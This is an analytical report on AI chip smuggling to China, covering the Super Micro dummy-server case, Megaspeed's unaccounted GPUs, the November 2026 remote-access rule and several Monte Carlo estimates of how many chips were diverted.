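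The review also covered only 11 transactions. EY had not chosen them at random, but a random sample might well have missed Company-1. If one dollar in 20 of sales came from Company-1, a random draw of 11 transactions, weighted by value, would have about a 57% chance (0.95^11) of including none that involved it. The reviewers found cases where documentation and tracking were "inconsistent or vague", but Super Micro still concluded that its compliance program was reasonably designed.

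The August 2025 audit went further, with Super Micro inspecting the rented warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work, in their place. The defendants allegedly used thousands of these dummies across Company-1's storage sites. Nonpro Archive's account adds that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

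An inspection like this checks whether the building contains the right number of objects with the right shape and labels. Replicas can pass it, and they presumably cost very little compared with servers worth a quarter of a million dollars each. An auditor could have exposed the replicas by asking someone to switch on a few machines chosen at random. But nobody expects servers in a warehouse to be running, and a friendly auditor would not have asked.

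Company-1's claim to have left scarce, very expensive hardware in boxes was suspicious in itself, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out.

### The visit by a US official

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, in which an official checks that exported goods are where the exporter declared them. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by unpacking some of the dummies from the August audit, using a hair dryer to remove and apply labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking everything in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. According to AsiaOne's report on the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

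It is unclear where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters report that the men took them from the real machines. The Justice Department does not specify their source in its releases. The real servers had allegedly left by December, so someone would have had to keep their stickers. If the stickers were genuine, an inspector who compared them with Super Micro's sales list would have found a perfect match.

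It is also unclear whether the officer was fooled. Prosecutors call the staging an "attempt to pass" the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a published letter (Supermicro, 2026) that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team", but he was defending a company that wanted to appear as a victim. The indictment came three months after the visit and about 29 months after the alleged scheme began. Investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived. If so, the officer had good reason to look convinced, and this last check may have worked.

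### Full records, false entries

Company-1's servers were probably better documented than most. Super Micro presumably had a serial number, buyer, declared end user and delivery address for each server, and some had also been audited. A registry built from these records would have had no gaps, so all of the error in the completeness formula would have been in f, the fraction of entries that are false.

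Dummy servers bias the inspections meant to measure f, the fraction of entries that are false. If inspectors who visit a false entry recognize it as false with probability d, they will report a false fraction of f × d. For example, if 10% of the entries are false and inspectors recognize one in five of those, they will report 2%, and anyone who relies on them will put completeness at 98% when it is really 90%. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting the error would require measuring d, perhaps by planting fakes and counting how many the inspectors catch.

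In this case d was low partly because the serial number was on a sticker that could be removed with a hair dryer. Inspectors who found the label therefore couldn't be sure they had found the machine it belonged to. Checks based on keys inside the chips are meant to solve this problem.

The insiders weakened the checks more than the stickers did, because a series of checks is strong only if the checks are independent. If five checks each have an even chance of catching a false customer and fail independently, about 3% of false customers get through all five. If one person can influence all five, the share could be 50% or more. Chang was allegedly involved in the orders, the leases, the auditors' access and the choice of an auditor. Super Micro's insiders did not control the Commerce Department's visit, but the people at the warehouse evidently knew about it in advance, since they had time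 to prepare.

### One founder or a wider weakness?

Few smugglers have the help of a company's co-founder, which is the main reason to treat this case as exceptional. In his letter, Liang blames the three individuals and calls Super Micro a victim. In August 2026 Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. It also concluded that the compliance staff had acted in good faith. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, calls the case a major success for federal law enforcement.

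The company's findings deserve some caution. The word "current" leaves out Liaw, who had already left the company. Super Micro also dismissed or otherwise disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The trouble apparently extended beyond the three defendants, though the company did not say what those employees had done.

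We also can't conclude much from the lack of charges against Super Micro. In *Super Micro*, Usvyatsky (2026) compares the case with that of MilliporeSigma, a chemicals supplier whose employee took part in an illegal export scheme to China. The Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, citing its voluntary disclosure, cooperation and quick remedies. Usvyatsky points out that the release on Liaw and the others mentions none of these. The grand jury subpoena came later, as did a Securities and Exchange Commission subpoena for documents about customers including Company-1.

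By contrast, The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* calls the pattern "structural". It argues that export controls depend almost entirely on the buyer's declared end use and the honesty of every company further down the supply chain, and that hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake for anyone willing to lie. The article also cites press reports accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, of setting up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. If those reports are right, the use of staged sites extends beyond the Super Micro case.

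Super Micro's record gives this view some support. The company's products or staff also figure in the ALX, Singapore and Keelung cases, and Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, notes earlier trouble over Iran. But the number of cases is limited evidence, because Super Micro sells so many AI servers that smugglers would often come across its products even if its controls were no worse than anyone else's. In the Singapore case, Super Micro was allegedly deceived, and other prosecutions involve Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise equipment.

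Liaw's rank probably explains the size of the alleged scheme better than it explains the methods. The Keelung defendants allegedly needed only an Nvidia manager, not a founder, to get their servers released. English and his partners apparently had nobody inside the seller to push their orders through, and the orders failed. These are only a few cases, and all of them came to light, but they suggest that an accomplice at the seller can get an order delivered that would otherwise have been refused.

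This case does not show that every server maker has billions of dollars of hardware missing from its recorded location. The weakness of the inspections is easier to generalize, because it did not depend on who Liaw was. Any customer with a warehouse, some replicas and advance notice could deceive an inspector who only reads labels, whichever company built the servers.

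## What do overseas cloud companies show about missing chips and hidden users?

Company-1 allegedly filled its warehouses with dummies. At Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, Nvidia's staff found many real chips, but far fewer than the company had imported. This is the closest public example of a stock count for AI chips. However, a stock count doesn't identify who uses the chips. Megaspeed buys servers, puts them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rents them out over the network, so its main customer, reportedly a Chinese technology group, never has to take delivery of them.

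### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 cataloged

The two figures come from a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025, which the research organization Epoch AI quotes in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The balance is

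136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

or 37% of the imports. A full balance would also subtract any chips that Megaspeed had lawfully sold, exported or scrapped, but no figures for those are public. The 37% is therefore the share that nobody has publicly accounted for, and the share that has really gone astray could be much smaller.

The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data company Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes the Bloomberg investigation. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear twice in these records, which would make the gap look too large. The records would not include direct shipments to other countries, which could make the gap look too small.

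The gap also appears to differ by chip generation. More than half of the imports were reportedly Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, the customs records show Megaspeed importing at least 68,000 Blackwells and at most 68,000 older chips. If Nvidia saw 5,000 Blackwells, at least 63,000 were missing from its count, and the other 81,000 chips in the catalog were older models. Nvidia would then have found at least 13,000 more older chips than the records show, and that surplus would hide part of the Blackwell shortage in the total.

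The mismatch may have a more mundane explanation. Bloomberg may have meant half of the value, which would be fewer chips, or the catalog may have included Blackwells in warehouses. But the example shows why a stock count has to check each model, and preferably each serial number, since the total can match even when the wrong chips are there. Nobody has published serial numbers for the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported or the 86,000 that Nvidia found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chips Nvidia found were among those Megaspeed imported.

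### Where could the other 50,000 be?

The missing chips could be in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start requiring permits for Southeast Asia. A company that expects to lose access to chips has good reason to buy them faster than it can find electricity for them. Even if they drew no more power than H100s, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But the official declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the missing ones.

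Storage is a less plausible explanation for the Blackwells, because most of them had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its figures. That is a long time to leave the most valuable chips on the market in boxes. The allegations about Company-1 also give reason to trust a count of boxes in a warehouse less than a count of running machines.

Some chips were probably in transit or newly delivered. Another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, perhaps after Nvidia had finished counting. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found $787 million of Nvidia imports from after Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. The earlier imports were worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 a chip. At that price, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, and fewer if they were the newest models. Late deliveries could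 therefore explain at most about half of the gap, and any that came after November 2025 are not included in the 136,000.

Nvidia may also have missed some of Megaspeed's data centers. The ones it described to Washington did not match Megaspeed's public account of its facilities. In a 2024 Mandarin presentation to investors, Megaspeed said only that its largest cluster was in "a specific area." Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding that advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. The number of missing chips would be the same whether an uncounted data center was in Thailand or Shanghai.

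Megaspeed could also have resold chips within Malaysia, which generally required no license at the time. Such sales would appear in its accounts, but those are private, and there is no public sign of sales on this scale.

The evidence for diversion to China is circumstantial. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers in December 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Eleven months later, it reported that restricted chips were running in a Chinese data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s, a recent Blackwell product, to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026). The report makes diversion by people around Megaspeed more plausible, but it does not by itself show that any of the 50,000 chips went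 to China. Epoch AI's estimate of national smuggling allows for the possibility that none of them did.

Nvidia has been more confident than the public figures justify. In mid-November 2025 it said that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it claimed to have identified "substantially" all of them. That word would be misleading if Nvidia had failed to find 37% of the chips, so it had probably found many more in the warehouses or was counting differently from Bloomberg. Nvidia could have settled the matter by publishing a count for each site and model.

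Even for the 86,000 chips, a careful inventory was out of date within about half a year, at least as to which cloud company was operating at Megaspeed's largest site. That site, by far its largest, was a Malaysian computing hub run by Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. Nvidia had seen "vast quantities" of servers there in autumn 2025. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had replaced Megaspeed for all 68.4 earmarked megawatts, enough to run about 55,000 H100s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Megaspeed may have moved the servers, sold them or left them for Zenlayer to use, and Nvidia would not comment on whether it knew about the change.

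### Who controls Megaspeed?

Ownership matters because US rules already required a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters in China, regardless of where the chips ended up. If Megaspeed is such a company, its imports would have needed licenses even if every chip were still in Malaysia.

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming business. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, who appears in other press reports as Alice Huang. In November 2023, the British Virgin Islands company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

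At the end of that year, Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash. It went on to import about 800 times that amount in Nvidia hardware without explaining where the money came from. Lenders or customers who pay in advance can finance a cloud company, so the gap isn't proof of anything, but it is an obvious thing for a seller to ask about. The New York Times found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office when it visited for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

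C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership through corporate records. It found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Even confirmed ties would be a much weaker connection than a Chinese parent company. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. Both could be right, because a company's registered shareholders don't always control or fund it.

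Accounts of Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed also differ. Stanciuc reports that an Nvidia lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she made out. Singapore's police treated her as one of the company's key controllers and concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). If the police are right, Nvidia had misjudged who was in charge of its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with her also created a conflict of interest, because the people at Nvidia who had to vet Megaspeed worked for him.

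### The investigations up to December 2026

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of the American investigation on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

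Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for five months when it stated that the company's chips were where they should be. The two positions are compatible, since a seller may drop a customer out of caution, but nobody who read only Nvidia's public assurances would have guessed that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The $787 million of later imports also suggests that a maker's refusal to sell does not reliably stop deliveries. Earlier orders may still have been on their way, and server makers and resellers hold their own stock. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's reported suppliers included the server maker Aivres as well as Nvidia.

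Singapore's police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025. They suspect false declarations in purchases of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense, gave her a warning and barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in November that the investigation of the company continues, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

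Singapore is looking for breaches of its own laws and does not enforce other countries' export controls, as its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, explained in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*. In the separate case against Li, Wei and Woon, he told reporters that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (*Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Oversight of a Singaporean company with servers in Malaysia and suppliers subject to American law is therefore split among three governments. As of December 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry had seen no clear evidence of violations.

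On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a license for anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but the rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The listing is an administrative decision, and no court has tested the evidence for it.

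Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On November 12 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA reported in *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be the first real check of the company's imports against its stock. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, it would be more convincing if the law firm published the GPUs' serial numbers, or at least let Nvidia and BIS check them.

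Congress has concentrated on what Nvidia knew. House investigators questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on December 1. By the committees' own count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026), though these numbers are hard to judge without the questions. At the Senate hearing two days later, he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for the smuggling (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

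Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letters would show when Nvidia received its first official warning, and whether that was before the records request of May 2025. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear on December 17.

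### Using a chip without moving it

Even if Megaspeed's census finds every chip, Chinese companies may have been using many of them. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. In *MegaSpeed*, a short review from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel call Alibaba the "primary customer" and write that they could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud for testing. With one dominant customer, Megaspeed would have little need to sell to the public.

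Customers can use rented servers from any country through ordinary remote access. The customer logs in, copies training data to storage in the data center, starts a program on the servers and later downloads the trained model, a large file of numbers. The chips stay in their racks throughout. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

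People can also carry the data by hand. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models in data centers that had Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home. A customs search of their luggage for smuggled chips would have found none, and every record of the chips' location would have been correct.

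The largest reported arrangement involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud was to buy 36,000 B200s (about 83,000 H100e) from Aivres for ByteDance to use in AI research and development. Most of this was still only planned in March 2026, despite the headline. An Aolani spokesperson said the company was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the $2.5 billion total.

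These accounts rest on press reports, many with unnamed sources, and not on court records. The lack of court records is unsurprising, because prosecutors had little reason to bring such cases. US export rules traditionally apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent generally needed no license to buy chips for a data center in Malaysia, and renting them out afterwards did not move them. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such use by Chinese customers as generally permitted if the cloud company screened those customers against sanctions lists and followed the restrictions on certain end uses.

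Nvidia has defended the practice as part of maintaining American leadership in AI, while some security officials consider it a loophole. The New York Times called the Southeast Asian data centers a "legal gray area". The law may have been less settled than the industry assumed. BIS makes claims in the preamble to its November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster considers significant but contestable.

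### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. Two parts of the rule matter for tracking.

BIS requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. If Megaspeed wanted to sell servers to a neighbor in the same Malaysian data center today, someone would have to apply for a license and name the buyer, so a lawful resale would leave a record with BIS for the first time. Chips that were already there and do not change hands still don't have to be recorded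 anywhere.

The other part deals with remote access directly. An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is

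12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

which is 95 eight-chip servers, drawing about one megawatt before cooling. In B200s it is only about 330 chips. The reported plan for ByteDance would exceed the threshold about 110 times over.

The threshold applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked" data centers that share resources and workloads as one unit. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 7,000 H100s without exceeding the limit by renting 700 in each of ten unconnected data centers. It could use these chips for separate experiments or to serve a finished model to users. Training one large model across all ten would be harder, and connecting them to do this might well make them count as linked.

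BIS also tried to cover customers who arrive after the chips are delivered. If a data center later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The applications could give BIS its first systematic data on who uses American chips abroad, but only from operators who choose to apply.

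The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" may be the hardest part to police. These systems choose which videos or products to show people, and BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. But ByteDance runs a video platform and Alibaba sells goods online, so both could plausibly use very large numbers of exempt chips. The same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. To confirm that a data center qualifies for the exemption, an inspector would have to know what the chips are computing as well as who is renting them.

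### What a perfect registry of owners would leave out

If BIS had a flawless registry of AI chips, the entry for a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba was renting from Megaspeed would correctly read "Megaspeed, Malaysia" but would not mention Alibaba.

| Question | Answer in a perfect registry? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does Megaspeed still hold the chips it imported? | Yes | — |
| Who ultimately controls Megaspeed? | No | Shareholder records, loans, payments |
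| Who rents the chips this month? | No | The cloud company's contracts and bills |
| Is the renter acting for someone else? | No | The renter's own contracts and payments |
| Are the chips training a model or recommending videos? | No | Job logs, or measurements in the data center |

Most of the other records in the table belong to companies with a commercial interest in keeping them private. These records also change much faster than ownership records. A server may have one owner for five years and a different user every hour, and a cloud company can divide the server's eight chips among several customers at once. A registry that recorded users as well as owners would need a feed from the cloud company's billing system, and its user records would be reliable only if the company reported honestly.

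A cloud company can also be deceived. It knows the name on the contract, much as Lenovo knew the name of the Thai company that Hsu gave as the end user. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company in a third country, and the new rule covers such "indirect" access if the exporter has knowledge of it. Renting this way is easier to hide than smuggling servers, because the renter needs only an account in another company's name and someone to pay the bill, while smugglers have to move heavy equipment and explain an empty warehouse.

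## How many chips have been smuggled?

Unlike chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, smuggled chips aren't where the records place them, and nobody has counted them. Three groups of researchers have estimated the number with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and record how the results spread out. The two estimates that cover both 2024 and 2025 are about 450,000 and 660,000 H100e.

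### Three related estimates

The oldest of the three estimates, which covers only 2024, is about 140,000 chips. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that the number would exceed 12,500.

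Grunewald and Fist model two routes into China. On the first, dealers sell chips that shell companies have bought in small lots. Grunewald and Fist assume 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means, which suit such wide ranges, are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year in total. On the second route, one to ten cloud companies in Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass 40% to 99% of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the dealers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. Most of the 140,000 chips therefore come from the dealers.

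They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applied to every listing, that makes

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

chips on offer in December 2024. The authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

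*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, simulates smuggling in 2025 and gets a median of 312,000 H100e. For 2024 it uses the CNAS figure and counts each chip as one H100e, which brings the total for the two years to 452,000. Its 90% interval for the total is the sum of the two years' lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. That interval is probably too wide, because two separate errors are seldom both extreme in the same direction.

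Epoch AI published the most recent full estimate in April 2026. It is also the highest, and the only one calculated from both ends of the smuggling route.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (about 103,000 H100e) | 17,000 to 770,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100e | 176,000 to 565,000 H100e |
| ChinaTalk, with the CNAS figure for 2024 | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.35 million H100e |
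| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100e | 64,000 to 419,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100e | 189,000 to 1.29 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing capacity tripled. Capacity grew faster because smugglers had moved on to Blackwell chips, which are more powerful. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both count a B200, a Blackwell chip, as equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 that the chips' peak speeds imply.

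The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk reuses the CNAS number for 2024. Epoch AI borrows the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales, and thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst for their comments. All three also rely on mostly the same newspaper investigations, so if those reporters were misled, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

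### From alleged diversions to a total

Epoch AI's first calculation starts with a list of 12 alleged schemes, which together moved about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e). The list leaves out attempts known to have failed.

Two of the 12 entries make up almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case contained 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, which Epoch AI assumes are mostly Blackwells, add the equivalent of another 111,000. The next largest entries, Li Ming ($140 million) and the cloud company Aperia ($250 million), are both from Singapore and add up to the $390 million in the Singapore prosecution.

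Defendants have admitted to hardly any of this smuggling in court. The entry for Hao Global is 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the 282,000. Based on Hsu's plea deal, Epoch AI believes that this many reached China. Sun later admitted to a conspiracy in the Super Micro case, but news reports of the plea don't give a number of chips. The other entries are allegations by prosecutors or journalists.

Epoch AI discounts the reported figures because some of the chips may not have reached China and some of the reports may be wrong. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, because the indictment alleges that Company-1 sent on "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It also assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists report is accurate, with a 90% interval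 of 61% to 94%.

With the midpoint of each range, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- the other ten cases, in full: 30,000
- sum, times 0.8 for reporting accuracy: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

These 153,000 H100e are the part of smuggling that has come to light. To get the whole, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that authorities or journalists ever find out about. At its central value of 25%, the result is

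153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median of about 530,000, so it must discount the allegations more than these midpoints do. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the last step.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 H100e | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 1,130,000 H100e | 612,000 H100e |
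| 60% | 470,000 H100e | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 353,000 H100e | 191,000 H100e |

The estimate also depends a good deal on how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. It falls from 612,000 H100e to about 435,000 if none did, and rises to about 790,000 if all 50,000 did. Checking the serial numbers of every chip held by this one company in Singapore could therefore remove several hundred thousand H100e of uncertainty from the estimate of national smuggling.

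### Where does the detection rate come from?

Epoch AI estimates the share of chip smuggling that authorities detect by looking at other crimes. It cites evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and considers these a better guide than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It adds that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also learn about earlier shipments.

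That last argument is a good one, because federal agents stopped only some of the goods in the Hao Global case but could then identify others from the company's records. The analogy with tax is weaker. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion its ordinary checks miss, but nobody has done this for chip sales. Taxpayers also file with the authority that checks them, while a server sold in Asia may never appear in an American filing. This suggests that a smaller share of chip smuggling is detected than of tax evasion.

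One reason to expect a higher detection rate is that it counts chips rather than schemes, and large schemes are harder to hide. If the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases were by far the two largest, investigators could have missed dozens of small dealers and still have found most of the chips. That would no longer hold if even one scheme as large as the Super Micro case remained undiscovered.

Epoch AI is also inconsistent about its own range. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while an endnote gives 10% to 60%. The endnote is probably what the simulation used. It states a median of 24.5%, and in a lognormal distribution, the skewed type that Epoch AI uses for the number of dealers, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends:

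√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245

If the upper end were 80%, the median would be 28%. The difference changes only the low end of the total, which would be 255,000 H100e using the endnote's figure and 191,000 using the main text's.

The detection rate is the main source of uncertainty. Varying it from 10% to 60% alone changes the estimated total by a factor of six. Epoch AI's full interval for this calculation, 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, spans a factor of about nine, so uncertainty about individual cases adds comparatively little.

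Detection also takes time. Lui was arrested only in October 2026 (Popa, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, 2026), so the chips he had allegedly smuggled were still undetected in April. Their discovery raises the detection rate for 2023 and 2024 without changing how many chips smugglers moved.

### From dealers in China to a total

Epoch AI's second calculation starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. Following the CNAS method, it multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then corrects for chips that never pass through a dealer.

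Epoch AI keeps the CNAS range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024. It widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because reporters published less about how many there were. It estimates that each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban, April to July 2025, it raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000, because the Financial Times had found that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. The Financial Times put total sales in those three months at $1 billion or more, based on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

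The typical dealer in this model sells about 1,560 chips a year, but the average is higher because a few dealers sell so many more than the rest. If sales are lognormal, the average is about 2,700, and about 3,200 in 2025 with the raised limit. A rebuilt version looks like this:

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers, middle of the range | 75 | 63 |
| Average chips per dealer | 2,700 | 3,200 |
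| Chips sold | 203,000 | 202,000 |
| H100e per chip, from Epoch AI's totals | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| H100e sold | 190,000 | 345,000 |

Dealers would then have sold about 535,000 H100e over the two years. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, since some Chinese companies arrange their own imports. The total is therefore

535,000 / 0.82 ≈ 650,000

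which is close to Epoch AI's simulated median of 700,000. Its interval is 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e.

The estimate depends on whether it uses the typical or the average dealer. With 1,560 chips per dealer, the 2024 figure drops from 203,000 chips to 117,000. Epoch AI takes a middle course, assuming that dealers vary individually but also have good and bad years together.

Most of the dealers' sales figures come from the dealers themselves, who had reason to impress a customer or a reporter. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25. Because the method counts sales rather than serial numbers, it could also count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another.

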